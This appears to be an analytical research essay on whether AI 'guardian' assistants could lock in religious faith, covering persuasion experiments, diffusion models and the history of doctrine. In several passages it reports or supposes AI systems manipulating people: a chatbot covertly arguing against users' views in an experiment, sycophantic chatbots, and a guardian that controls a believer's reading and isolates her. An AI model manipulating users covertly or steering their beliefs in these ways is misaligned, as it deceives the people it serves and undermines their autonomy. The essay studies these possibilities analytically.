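Fading matters less if an assistant can repeat itself. Suppose that each monthly conversation strengthens a belief by 9 points, that 40% of the gain survives to the next month, and that the gains simply add up. The total then levels off at 9/(1 − 0.4) = 15 points just after each conversation and 6 points just before the next. After a few months of silence, only a point or two would be left. On these rough assumptions, regular conversations could sustain a belief indefinitely, but only while they continued. People may also stop listening after hearing many versions of the same argument.

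The main part of the experiment by Velez and colleagues most closely resembles everyday use of an assistant. They recruited 3,160 American voters, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly divided them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation at the end in which the chatbot argued openly, held with users whose chatbot had until then been neutral, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Covert persuasion failed largely because the chatbot had too few chances to attempt it. Even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned.

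A believer who has asked for help has removed that obstacle, because her assistant can raise the subject of faith every morning. The result is less discouraging for a guardian than for a company that hopes to change its users' religion secretly. But the experiment shows how little of an ordinary week involves any one belief, and it lasted eight weeks.

To test whether an AI assistant keeps people's beliefs steady, researchers would have to follow believers with and without one and count how many stop believing. Belief in God is already fairly stable. In a New Zealand survey that Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, about 17% of people changed their answer on whether they believed in God at least once in eleven years, or a little under 2% a year. If believers stop believing at roughly that rate, a one-year trial with about 2,600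 people in each group would have a good chance of showing whether an assistant halves it. Such a trial is affordable, but it would not show whether the effect lasts twenty years.

### Whether AI itself weakens faith

Jackson and colleagues used the same survey, along with four other studies, to argue that robots and AI drive people away from religion. Across 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, religiosity fell by about 3% per decade where industrial robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare. The link held after the researchers controlled for national wealth and other technology. In New Zealand, people had 45% lower odds of believing in God for each standard deviation of exposure to AI in their jobs. Among 238 employees of an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI, those who worked with it more were less religious a few weeks later, even allowing for how religious they had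 been at the start. Finally, 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction.

Their explanation is that people turn to religion partly for practical help, such as a cure or a good harvest, and that AI seems able to provide such help in ways that ordinary science does not. If they are right, the assistant that defends the woman's faith also gives her fewer occasions to pray when it explains her test results and sorts out her debts, and its arguments about doctrine would not change that.

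The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The comparison between countries used robots as a proxy for AI, and the New Zealand research measured exposure by how much a job involved programming. When the researchers followed the same New Zealanders over time, the association persisted but was very small. Devout people may also avoid AI in the first place. Jackson and colleagues found that religious people view automation less favourably, and *God or the Machine?* examines the same pattern in surveys in Chile and the United States. However, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that among 695 Americans, the more religious were more open to moral advice from AI, mainly because they sought moral advice from more sources in general.

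The years since 2023 have been a partial test, because chatbots have gone from a novelty to a tool that hundreds of millions of people use every week. Pew Research Center's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025) found neither a collapse nor a revival in religion. A few steady years in one country can't rule out a slow effect, and Pew also notes that Americans in every birth cohort have become less religious as they have aged. This drift began before chatbots, so an AI meant to keep a person's beliefs steady would have to stop it too.

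A machine may also be poor at passing on a faith. *Exposure to robot preachers undermines religious commitment*, a separate study by the same group (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023), reports the effect named in its title. The study draws on theories of social learning, according to which people adopt a faith partly from others who visibly live by it. An assistant can't fast or go to prison for its beliefs, but it could send the woman to people who do. A good guardian might spend more time getting her to Mass than arguing with her. A flattering one could keep her away from other believers, since *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that such chatbots make dealing with other people seem like more effort over time.

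### When both sides have equally able AI

In most of the experiments, a well-prepared AI tries to persuade someone who has no help. A believer with an AI guarding her beliefs would be better able to resist, but anyone trying to change her mind would also be better equipped. None of these studies exposed a person for months to two equally capable AIs, one defending her beliefs and the other challenging them, so predicting the outcome is a matter of judgement.

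The guardian has the advantage in a contest of arguments. It speaks to her every day with her permission, can answer an opposing argument within seconds, and has some control over whether she hears that argument. An outside AI needs an open conversation to have much effect, and the guardian can advise her not to start one. If an outside AI does change her views, the results on political views suggest that most of the effect would fade within months, even if nobody tried to undo it.

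People seem easier to move away from a view than further into it, which is the main advantage of an AI that attacks a person's beliefs over one that defends them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed the user's opinion shifted it more than other chatbots did. The facts may also favour one side. An AI defending the belief that the Earth is six thousand years old has to argue against the geological evidence, and more capable AI on both sides would probably put it at a greater disadvantage with anyone who heard both. Claims about the Trinity are much safer because physical evidence can't test them.

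Beliefs are harder to protect when they fade without anyone attacking them. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes research finding that general-purpose chatbots often leave religion out when people ask about grief or marriage. A woman who gets good secular advice for ten years may come to think about God less without ever meeting an argument that her guardian could answer. A guardian that handled all her questions could prevent this by bringing faith into its replies, but she might find it tiresome enough to switch off.

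An assistant would probably succeed in defending a believer's faith if she let it choose her reading, answer all her questions and steer her towards devout company, at least for as long as she put up with it. For someone who consults it only when troubled, the evidence suggests that each conversation strengthens belief temporarily, but it is little guide to whether she will still believe in old age. This is a problem for the spread view, because light use is cheaper and less intrusive, and so presumably easier to copy.

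## What strategic awareness means and whether lock-in requires it

The Catholic woman who asks an assistant to look after her faith may be thinking only about the near future. On the foresight view, people like her won't lock in their values permanently, because doing so requires being "strategic about the singularity". The phrase covers several beliefs, and a person can hold one without the others.

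### Four levels of awareness

1. Present effects. A pastor thinks AI is helping or harming faith now, perhaps because the teenagers in his church take their questions about God to a chatbot.
2. Transformation. He expects AI to overtake human ability and remake the world.
3. Persistence. He believes that the choices people make around that time could last for centuries, or forever.
4. Planning. He acts on that belief, so that something he values will still exist in the distant future.

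Full strategic awareness combines the last three. Concern about present effects is already common. In Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), Southern Baptist leaders cite a survey in which 61% of American Protestant churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

The levels don't strictly build on one another. Many Christians believe that the Church will last until the end of the world because Jesus promised it would, and Christians believed this long before computers. Because they expect God to preserve the Church, they have little reason to plan for its permanence. Devout people also think about eternity more than most, but mainly about the eternity of the soul. A mother who fears for her son's salvation has a strong motive to keep him in the faith until he dies, whether or not she has an opinion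 about what settlers in another galaxy will believe.

### Who would have to be aware

A worker whose employer automatically pays part of his wages into a pension may retire comfortably without ever having thought about old age, because somebody else thought about it for him. A group could likewise lock in its values through someone else's foresight, so it matters whose awareness the foresight view requires.

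If lock-in requires every adopter to be strategically aware, it is limited to the few believers who think about the singularity. If only the first adopter must be aware, it hardly matters how rare such people are, because one is enough. A leader's awareness could also be enough for all of their followers. For example, a bishop who thinks thousands of years ahead could recommend an assistant to parishioners who don't. A company might make its guardian AI hard to leave because customers who stay keep paying, which requires foresight about revenue but not about the singularity. Or the AI could look ahead for a user who never asks about the singularity.

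The foresight view concludes something about how many people would opt in. That conclusion follows only if each person needs strategic awareness to opt in.

### The argument for necessity

The commenter who defended the foresight view gave the argument in a sentence. Spelled out, it goes as follows.

1. Lasting lock-in needs someone to see that permanence is possible and worth securing.
2. People who see this are seldom orthodox.
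3. Few orthodox people want their values not to change at all.
4. So few people will opt in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the world's 8 billion people see that permanence is possible, that a tenth of those are orthodox, and that a tenth of the orthodox ones want no change at all. That leaves 4 million people, or one in 2,000, who meet all three conditions. They would be the only adopters if everyone had to meet the conditions personally. But if one in a hundred of them leads a congregation of 500 that follows the leader's advice, another 20 million people adopt the practice without meeting any of the conditions.

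### Whether anyone must see permanence coming

The best reason to think lock-in requires someone to be strategically aware is that arrangements fail when nobody maintains them. Even rare accidents would end most instructions within a millennium. To prevent such accidents, somebody has to keep copies of the assistant in distant places, transfer the instruction to a new model when the developer retires the old one, and decide who holds the password after the brother dies. This takes effort now, while most of the benefit comes after everyone involved is dead, and people rarely go to that trouble for a result they neither expect nor value.

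People with no interest in a believer's creed might make it permanent for her. For example, a settler in space who had never thought past her grandchildren would be protected by Forethought's nightwatchmen, which other people would have designed to last for billions of years.

The AI safety researcher who predicted that isolation would become cheap also suggested that a society might give votes only to people alive at the time of the singularity, because if every new person could vote, power would go to whoever produced the most descendants. Devout members of that first electorate could be an important voting bloc forever, even if none of them had planned it. And if medicine ended ageing, the elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. The voting rule and the nightwatchmen require someone to look far ahead, but that person could be a secular lawyer with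 different aims.

### A pastor asks for advice

The same researcher imagined a pastor who asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. The scenario is set within a year of the best systems becoming able to automate AI research. The AI tells him that members will become more faithful over time if the congregation deliberately uses AI to defend its faith, and will lose their religion if it doesn't. The pastor asks what to do, and the AI recommends particular content filters, monitoring systems and a curriculum to prepare young people against doubt. Some of the congregation follow the advice and keep their faith through the singularity and for a long time afterward.

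The pastor can ask his question with only the concern about AI's present effects that most American churchgoers already have. He learns from the answer that contact with AI could empty his church. He doesn't learn that the filters might outlast the century, and he doesn't need to. His parishioners know even less, since they only install what he recommends. The plan could therefore work even if no human in the church ever thought about permanence.

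A defender of the foresight view could reply that the AI saw it coming, so lock-in still required foresight. But an orthodox pastor can consult an AI as easily as an atheist can. Once anyone can get a good forecast by asking for one, even if far-sighted people are seldom orthodox, that no longer limits how many orthodox believers act on foresight.

Now suppose the AI also tells the pastor that the filters will probably fix what the congregation's children believe for life. That answer alone brings him to the persistence level. If he goes ahead, he is planning lock-in. But he might be appalled and choose something milder, so awareness could prevent lock-in as well as cause it. Under the global rule on permanent commitments suggested in the original exchange, only people who knew they were locking themselves in could do so lawfully. But the rule would apply only to commitments that somebody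 recognised as permanent, and a set of content filters doesn't look like one.

The story has weak points. The AI's forecast is far better than current research could support, since the experiments on AI and belief covered a couple of months at most. An honest AI today would have to tell the pastor that nobody knows, and he might then do nothing. The pastor also has to ask for a forecast, and he won't get one if he only wants help with his newsletter.

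The researcher doesn't explain in detail how the faith would last afterwards, either. Children grow up and software changes, so someone has to keep renewing the protection. An assistant told to keep a congregation faithful might notice these threats and propose remedies without being asked. How far ahead it looked would depend on its developer and on the request. A request to keep only the current members faithful would expire when they died, so it would last indefinitely only if they lived indefinitely.

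The claim that lock-in requires foresight is therefore strongest for the longest-lasting lock-in, but even then an AI or whoever designs the political settlement could supply the foresight. The case that ordinary believers need it is weak.

### Outcomes that nobody pursued

Lock-in may not require foresight even from an AI. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why deliberate acts have results nobody expected. Besides ignorance and error, he included the "imperious immediacy of interest", which is wanting the immediate result so much that one doesn't consider its other consequences. A believer who only wants her doubts to stop tonight fits this description.

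The distance between the rails on most of the world's railways shows how long a short-sighted choice can last. George Stephenson more or less copied it from the colliery wagonways of north-east England. In 1846, Parliament made it the standard for new passenger lines in Great Britain, largely so that goods could cross the country without changing trains. Nobody involved was trying to set the standard for twenty-first-century China, but it lasted because changing it became too expensive.

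Unplanned effects can also erode a group's values, as in one of Merton's own examples. Following Max Weber, he noted that Puritan asceticism made people hard-working and thrifty, which made them rich, and that wealth then wore the asceticism away. A congregation that handed its spiritual life over to software might lose its faith in a similar way. If nobody is planning, values could last or decay, so the spread view is incomplete without a reason to expect them to last.

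The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Variation and Selective Retention in Socio-Cultural Evolution* (1965) that customs can come to serve a purpose nobody understands, provided that groups differ, something consistently favours some variants over others, and groups preserve the favoured variants and pass them on. The variation is "blind" in that nobody knows beforehand which variants will do well.

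Suppose a thousand congregations of equal size adopt different rules about AI for trivial reasons, and ten of them happen to use strict guardians. Their exit rate, the share of members who leave each year, is 0.2%, while in the other 990 it is 2%. If we ignore births, deaths and conversions, the strict congregations' share of the remaining believers rises from 1% to about 6% after a century and 70% after three centuries, without anyone planning it. But by then fewer than 1% of the original number of believers are left, and the strict congregations have themselves lost almost half their members. This kind of selection increases the strict believers' share of those who remain, but their number would grow only if they had more children or more imitators.

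Elster thought social scientists were much too ready to find hidden purposes in customs. He argued in *Ulysses and the Sirens* that a practice's benefits to a group don't by themselves explain why the group has it. If nobody intended the practice, one must also name a mechanism through which the benefits keep it going. Someone who predicts that religions will adopt guardians because guardians preserve religions hasn't named such a mechanism.

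In the example of the thousand congregations, selection works because people who stay in a church keep using its software and people who leave stop. But this selection is slow, needing three centuries and a tenfold difference in exit rates, and AI developers now replace their models every year or so. If a guardian's character changes with each new model, selection has little to preserve.

The spread view can avoid part of Elster's objection, because his demand applies to people who explain a practice by its benefits. Believers might adopt guardians because a cousin has one or a rival is watching, and permanence might follow as a side effect, as it did with Stephenson's gauge, which he did not choose for its long life. Defenders of the spread view would then have to show that these everyday motives are strong enough, and that something stops people from undoing the result later.

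### What religious leaders expect from AI

Some evidence suggests that people who foresee lock-in are seldom orthodox. Many people who worry about the long-term effects of AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey of its members, 86% were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Technologists who talk about superintelligence in religious terms usually aren't defending a traditional faith either. *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025) mentions Anthony Levandowski, who founded a "church of AI", and Bryan Johnson, who said, "We will create God in our own image." Both men expect AI to transform the world, but few Christian or Muslim leaders would consider them orthodox.

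Leaders of established religions have been catching up. In 2023, Southern Baptists passed a resolution that Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denomination. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the resolution committed them to "proactively engage and shape" the technology before it affected their churches. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* quotes a 2025 letter in which the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

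More than 800 public figures released the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among them Moore, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. They clearly expect transformation and are acting on that expectation. But they want to hold superintelligence back, and someone who hopes it won't arrive soon has little reason to work out how it could preserve a creed.

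Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Kim and Moore among the signatories of another statement in Rome the following day. The overlap suggests a small circle, as the foresight view would predict, but outsiders are trying to enlarge it. A week later, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the organisation AI and Faith announced a project to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for guiding their communities through AI's risks. IST's announcement, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025), names the Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, as a supporter.

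The Vatican has given advanced AI more sustained attention than any other religious body described here. Days after his election, Pope Leo XIV said AI was the biggest challenge facing humanity, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, and he made it the subject of his first encyclical. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, calls the present changes "epochal" in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) quotes the commission's description of "an intense race" to get from self-improving AI to artificial general intelligence, which is close to how AI researchers describe the start of the singularity. But the commission fears that people will redesign human nature or, as Mares (2026) reports, trust machines so completely that a "virtual God" replaces the living one. These passages don't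 discuss using AI to hold Catholics to the faith.

In July 2026, the Vatican hosted about 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and some 20 leading AI researchers, for a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) quotes one of the laureates, the physicist Brian Schmidt, who estimated that he could reach a million people and the pope two billion. If a leader's strategic awareness is enough for lock-in, a pope who has it could matter more than a million parishioners who do.

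The clearest statement about persistence came from outside the Church. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo and other leaders, says that today's choices about AI will fundamentally shape the world future generations inherit, and it calls for a binding treaty. Its drafters, listed by Benanti, Bengio and colleagues in *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, were mostly AI scientists and public figures.

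Jones comes closest to a plan for preserving religion. Writing for a religious audience, Jones discusses superintelligence and loss of control, warns that AI could slowly change a religious group's priorities, and approves of the advice to "preserve through change what must not be lost." Jones proposes doing this through regulation and a careful choice of tools.

Southern Baptist leaders were much less far-sighted in the Brentwood Statement, which is almost entirely about topics like sermons, counselling and privacy. They also affirm that God controls the development of AI and that nothing people create will surprise Him. Someone who believes this might see no need to prepare for the singularity, though it didn't stop Southern Baptists from resolving in 2023 to shape technology in advance.

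The Faith-AI Covenant is harder to place. It held its first roundtable in New York in spring 2026, with more than 15 religious groups and AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Its co-chairs, Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi and Joanna Shields, wrote in the Taipei Times that the real question is who determines the values in AI systems that billions of people use. They support a "verified, consensus-based body of religious knowledge" to reduce inaccurate or harmful interpretations, and they want to protect users' "cognitive liberty". Nobody at the roundtable was proposing lock-in. But if most assistants answered religious questions from the same approved text, they would spread one version of each tradition everywhere, and the local variations from which new doctrines grow might become rarer. The participants might never agree on such a text, since one of them, Rabbi Diana Gerson, told The Philadelphia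 Inquirer that religious communities see priorities differently.

| Who | Highest level clearly reached | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Brentwood Statement | Present effects | Careful use of AI in ministry |
| Faith-AI Covenant | Present effects, with a hint of persistence | A say in the values of AI systems |
| Moore and Kim | Transformation | No superintelligence without consensus and consent |
| International Theological Commission | Transformation | A Christian answer to plans to redesign humans |
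| Levandowski and Johnson | Transformation | A new religion or a man-made god |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI* | Persistence, with some planning | A treaty that keeps AI under human control |
| Jones | Transformation, with some planning | Regulation, and preserving what matters |

None of them publicly proposes using AI to hold a creed fixed forever, which supports the foresight view for now. But the evidence is mostly about Western Christians. For Islam, Richardson cites only a visiting scholar at Cambridge and a journalist, which tells us little about Muslims, the quarter of the world that the original objector mentioned first. A leader who intended to lock in a creed might also keep quiet about it. And awareness is growing fast, with only three years between the Southern Baptists' resolution and a papal encyclical. People who have argued about the singularity online for a decade may fairly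 be called "seldom orthodox", but the phrase may soon not fit the wider group of people who take the singularity seriously.

### Wanting no change at all

The remaining step in the argument is that few orthodox people want their values to stay exactly as they are, which is probably true. John Henry Newman, later a cardinal, argued in 1845 that Christian doctrine develops over time. The International Theological Commission holds that each person must keep rediscovering their identity in dialogue with God. According to Richardson, David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology, believes that Jewish communities deal with new technology through local rules that adapt to change while preserving core values. A believer who told an AI assistant "never let me change" might be going against her own tradition. Dai recalled an alignment researcher who doubted that many people would want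 an AI to lock in their current beliefs.

But people can lock in their values without wanting to stay exactly the same. Even in Kalman's description, the core stays fixed while everything around it adapts. A Catholic may be glad for her politics, her taste in hymns and her understanding of the Trinity to change, so long as she never stops believing in Christ. An assistant that helped her grow only in ways that kept her in the Church would lock in the value she cares about most, and she would call the result spiritual growth.

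She doesn't need to want anything about the distant future either. If she wants each Monday not to lose her faith that week, then after three thousand Mondays she has kept it for almost sixty years without ever asking for it to be permanent. For most believers, opting in would be a small decision that they saw no reason to revisit, and they would probably make it with their friends, clergy and rivals in mind. The argument for necessity assumes instead that it is a single decision made with eternity in view.

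## Spread by imitation

The practice would be easy to start. About 6 billion people identify with a religion. If one in a million of them thought each year of asking an AI assistant to guard their faith, about 6,000 people would try it in the first year. They might be anxious parents, converts frightened by a doubt, or people who try everything their phone can do. None of them would need to think about the singularity. Further spread would depend on whether other believers copied them.

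### Whom people copy

Researchers who study cultural evolution try to explain how customs change by looking at how people pass them on. They find that people prefer to copy those who are visibly good at something or, when skill is hard to judge, those whom others already admire and watch. *Trusting the experts* also lists copying the majority among the common biases in social learning, where "bias" means only that people don't choose at random whom to copy.

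Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson first suggested that prestige is an indirect sign of success, according to *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White developed the idea in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argue that natural selection favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful people. Learners then evolved a tendency to flatter those people, because it let them stay close and learn more.

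A preacher with a million followers already receives this kind of deference. If he mentions that his own family uses a guardian AI, some of his followers will install one without asking how it works. Later, when most families in a congregation have one, a newcomer may get one because it is the custom there.

Copying success works more slowly, because it takes about twenty years to find out whether a guardian keeps children in the faith. Parents who have seen two of their three children leave it might well copy a family whose four grown children all still go to church, though that family may just have had a happier home. In the first decade, people would have to rely on prestige, or on quick results such as a friend who says she sleeps better now that her doubts have stopped.

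The practice could spread even if it didn't benefit its users. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* cites earlier work showing that harmful traits can persist when people learn from peers, teachers and strangers as well as from their parents.

### Copying without knowing why

People have long followed practices whose purpose they didn't understand, especially with food. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. But amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause serious harm over the years, so a cook who skipped a step wouldn't notice anything wrong at the time. Cooks follow the whole procedure because that is how they learned it.

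Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, tested the idea with a wheel that rolled down a track. Each participant moved weights along the spokes to make the wheel faster, then passed results on to the next person in a chain. Participants also predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels got faster over the generations, but the predictions did not improve. Letting participants hand down their theories as well had no noticeable effect on progress. The theories were mostly too simple, so they narrowed what the next person tried.

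Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in the study, draws a different lesson. He said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that learners "do not tinker at random", and pointed out that the students had avoided changes that would obviously slow the wheel. A later rerun in Gothenburg, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, found that people bring general technical knowledge to the task.

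This is compatible with the spread view, because that view requires much less ignorance than the manioc cook's. A believer who installs a guardian knows that it is supposed to keep her faithful. The view requires only that she not realize the arrangement might outlast her century.

People can spread a practice by copying it without understanding it, but they are less likely to keep it effective when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who don't know why a technique works will struggle to adapt it to new conditions. Suppose a family copies its neighbours' settings without knowing which of them matters. If the next version of the assistant handles that setting differently, the family might rely for years on an assistant that no longer protects its values.

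### How fast imitation works

In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a simple model of how new products spread. Let *F* be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*. Then

*dF/dt* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

The last bracket is the share who have not yet adopted. As *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* explains, *p* is the rate at which people adopt independently, and *q* is the rate of imitation, whose effect increases as *F* grows. Almost all new adopters are pioneers at first, but most are imitators once *F* passes *p*/*q*.

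The number of new adopters per year peaks when *F* = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*, which is just under half if *p* is small. Solving the equation from a start of zero gives the date of the peak:

*t* = ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*)

If *p* is 0.000001 a year, which matches the one believer in a million who has the idea unprompted, the peak comes after about 26 years when *q* is 0.5 and about 7 years when *q* is 2. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *q* for AI guardians. Marketing researchers have tended to find a *q* of around 0.4 a year for ordinary consumer goods, so 2 would be very fast. But a believer who already has an assistant only has to give it one instruction, without buying anything or waiting for a delivery.

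*The Bass Model*, a university teaching note, points out that a lower *p* means a longer wait before growth becomes visible. But even making pioneers ten times as common brings the peak forward by less than five years if *q* is 0.5, and by little more than one year if *q* is 2. Someone among billions is bound to try it, but how fast it spreads depends mostly on how readily others copy.

Two assumptions in the model favour the spread view. First, *F* is a share of the people who will eventually adopt. If only 1% of believers would ever want a guardian, the same curve describes how adoption spreads through that 1%, so the model doesn't determine whether the ceiling is 1% or 90%. Second, the model assumes that nobody quits. If a fraction *w* of users gave up each year, the early growth rate would be roughly *q* − *w*. With *q* at 0.5 and 40% of users quitting each year, the number of users would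 take about seven years to double instead of seventeen months. If *w* were larger than *q*, the practice would never spread beyond the pioneers and a few of their friends.

### Whether there is enough time

How much the speed of imitation matters depends on how long believers have to lock in their creed. Those who wait too long might lose the chance. For instance, governments could forbid permanent commitments when they hand power to superintelligent AI, or people could permanently divide up votes and resources around that time.

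The two dates in the AI Futures Project's scenario, 2030 without a deal and 2040 under Plan A, can serve as deadlines. Suppose that good guardians become widely available in 2028, that all 6 billion believers would eventually adopt one, and that *p* is one in a million. The Bass model then gives these numbers of users.

| Time available | Users if *q* = 0.5 | Users if *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (to 2030) | About 20,000 | About 160,000 |
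| 12 years (to 2040) | About 5 million | Nearly all |
| 30 years (to 2058) | About 5 billion | Nearly all |

In two years, imitation produces few adopters at either speed. If even a tenth of the 4 million far-sighted believers in the invented example above acted before 2030, they would outnumber all the imitators. A short window therefore supports the foresight view, but not for the reason the commenter gave. Adopters still wouldn't need to understand the singularity to lock in their values, but only those who did would have a reason to hurry.

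With twelve years, the answer depends almost entirely on *q*. As a side effect, Plan A's delay would give imitation another decade. Secular workplaces would also be less of an obstacle, since only 8% of Americans have paid work in the scenario's mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But the same article describes the decade as an attempt to keep everything reversible. Believers who started using a guardian in 2031 would have nine years to lose interest in it, and churches and governments would have time to object.

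The speed of adoption hardly matters if the opportunity never closes. Even with *q* at 0.05, a tenth of the slower rate in the table, adoption would peak after about 216 years, far less than the billion years the commenter had in mind. But a longer period for adopting the practice also gives people more time to abandon it. Over two centuries it could spread to every congregation and then go out of fashion, unless something had made it hard to give up in the meantime.

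### Practices that take more than one friend

In the Bass model, each new adopter makes everyone else slightly more likely to join, wherever they live. Colds and news can spread through a single contact, but the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that costly, risky or controversial behaviour often doesn't. They called such behaviour a complex contagion, meaning that a person needs to see at least two different people doing it before joining in, and repeated exposure to one person isn't enough.

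They gave four possible reasons. Some practices are more worthwhile when others take part. People may doubt that a new thing works until several acquaintances confirm it, and may fear looking strange until enough friends have accepted it. Excitement also builds in groups. A guardian that reads your messages and vets your friends is intrusive enough to raise at least the doubt about whether it works and the fear of looking strange.

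This makes scattered pioneers much less useful. Suppose the 6,000 first-year users are spread at random among 6 billion believers, and each believer has ten close friends. The expected number of believers with two pioneers among their friends is 6 billion × 45 × (0.000001)², or about 0.27. Probably no believer would have two friends who used a guardian, and if everyone insisted on two, the practice would stop spreading.

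Long-distance friendships do less to spread a guardian than to spread news. In *The Theory of Complex Contagions*, adding distant ties to a simulated network stopped a product from spreading, because a recommendation that came through a distant tie arrived alone. Complex contagions spread better where people's friends know one another, and they pass between groups where several friendships connect them. Religious communities often have both kinds of connection. If a pastor persuades six families in a prayer group, the other members see several examples at once, and two congregations that share a school have dozens of ties. A guardian might therefore spread throughout one denomination but remain almost unknown in another.

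Researchers disagree about how easily such practices stall. Centola and Macy used absolute thresholds, so nobody adopted a behaviour after seeing just one friend do it. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave people a small chance of adopting after one contact and a larger chance after several. In most of their simulations, networks with random ties spread the behaviour at least as far as tightly knit ones. Even under the conditions that favoured them most, tightly knit networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations. Their advantage shrank further when people kept influencing their friends long after adopting. The user of a guardian meant for life would have decades to influence others, but only if those people knew about the guardian, which might be invisible on a phone.

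The need for reinforcement itself seems to be real. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) analysed a nationwide marketing experiment in which people had one or two friends whom the researchers had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Two friends together had more effect than their separate influences would explain. If reinforcement matters for a coupon, it probably matters more for software that manages a person's faith.

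Adoption would most likely start slowly. In the Bass model, the imitation coefficient *q* would be low while users were rare and would rise once they clustered. A slow start strengthens the timing argument against the spread view if the window is short, but matters little if the window stays open. Competition for status could also win over people whom a friend's example would not.

### Hell for non-believers

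The doctrine of hell, the rejoinder's example of an older device for enforcing faith, had no single inventor. In most of the Hebrew Bible, all the dead go to the same shadowy place, Sheol. In the Book of Daniel, some of the dead will wake to everlasting life and others to everlasting contempt. Most scholars date that passage to the 160s BC, when a Greek king was killing Jews for keeping their law. It addressed a pressing question about what God would do for people who had died for being faithful. The Gospels warn of Gehenna, named after a valley outside Jerusalem, and the Qur'an later described the punishment of unbelievers at length.

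Christian leaders tied the threat to Church membership during quarrels with other Christians. In the 250s, Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, was fighting rivals who had set up breakaway churches when he insisted that there was no salvation outside the Church. In the early fifth century, Augustine argued that the damned would be tormented forever, against fellow Christians who hoped their torment would end. In 1442, the Council of Florence declared that pagans, Jews, heretics and schismatics would all go into everlasting fire unless they joined the Church before they died.

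The doctrine spreads partly because believers have an urgent reason to teach it. A mother who thinks unbelievers burn in hell will make sure her son believes, and a missionary will cross an ocean to warn strangers. Neither needs to care whether the doctrine survives. Believers' sacrifices may also have made the doctrine more convincing. Henrich (2007) argues in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion* that extravagant acts such as martyrdom influence what onlookers learn.

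Some people did understand that fear of the afterlife could restrain behavior. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, thought earlier Romans had been wise to use terrors of the underworld to keep the common people in order. Origen, a Christian theologian of the third century, suspected that punishment after death would eventually end, but thought it unwise to say much about this to people whom even the fear of eternal punishment barely restrained. Both men were aware of the present effects of this fear on their contemporaries, but neither was planning to fix a creed for a thousand years.

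Such beliefs may have spread because they helped societies grow, but the evidence is disputed. On the "Big Gods" hypothesis, people who think a god is watching them are less likely to cheat strangers, so societies with punishing gods could become larger and displace others. In 2019, a team led by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse used Seshat, a databank of past societies, and reported in Nature that large societies appeared before such gods. Beheim, Atkinson and Bulbulia (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, objected that the result depended on how the team had handled gaps in the records. The team had treated missing evidence of moralizing gods as evidence that there were none. Because early societies left few written records, this would make such gods seem to have appeared late. Retraction Watch reported that the team retracted the paper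 after reanalysing its data, which weakened its conclusions.

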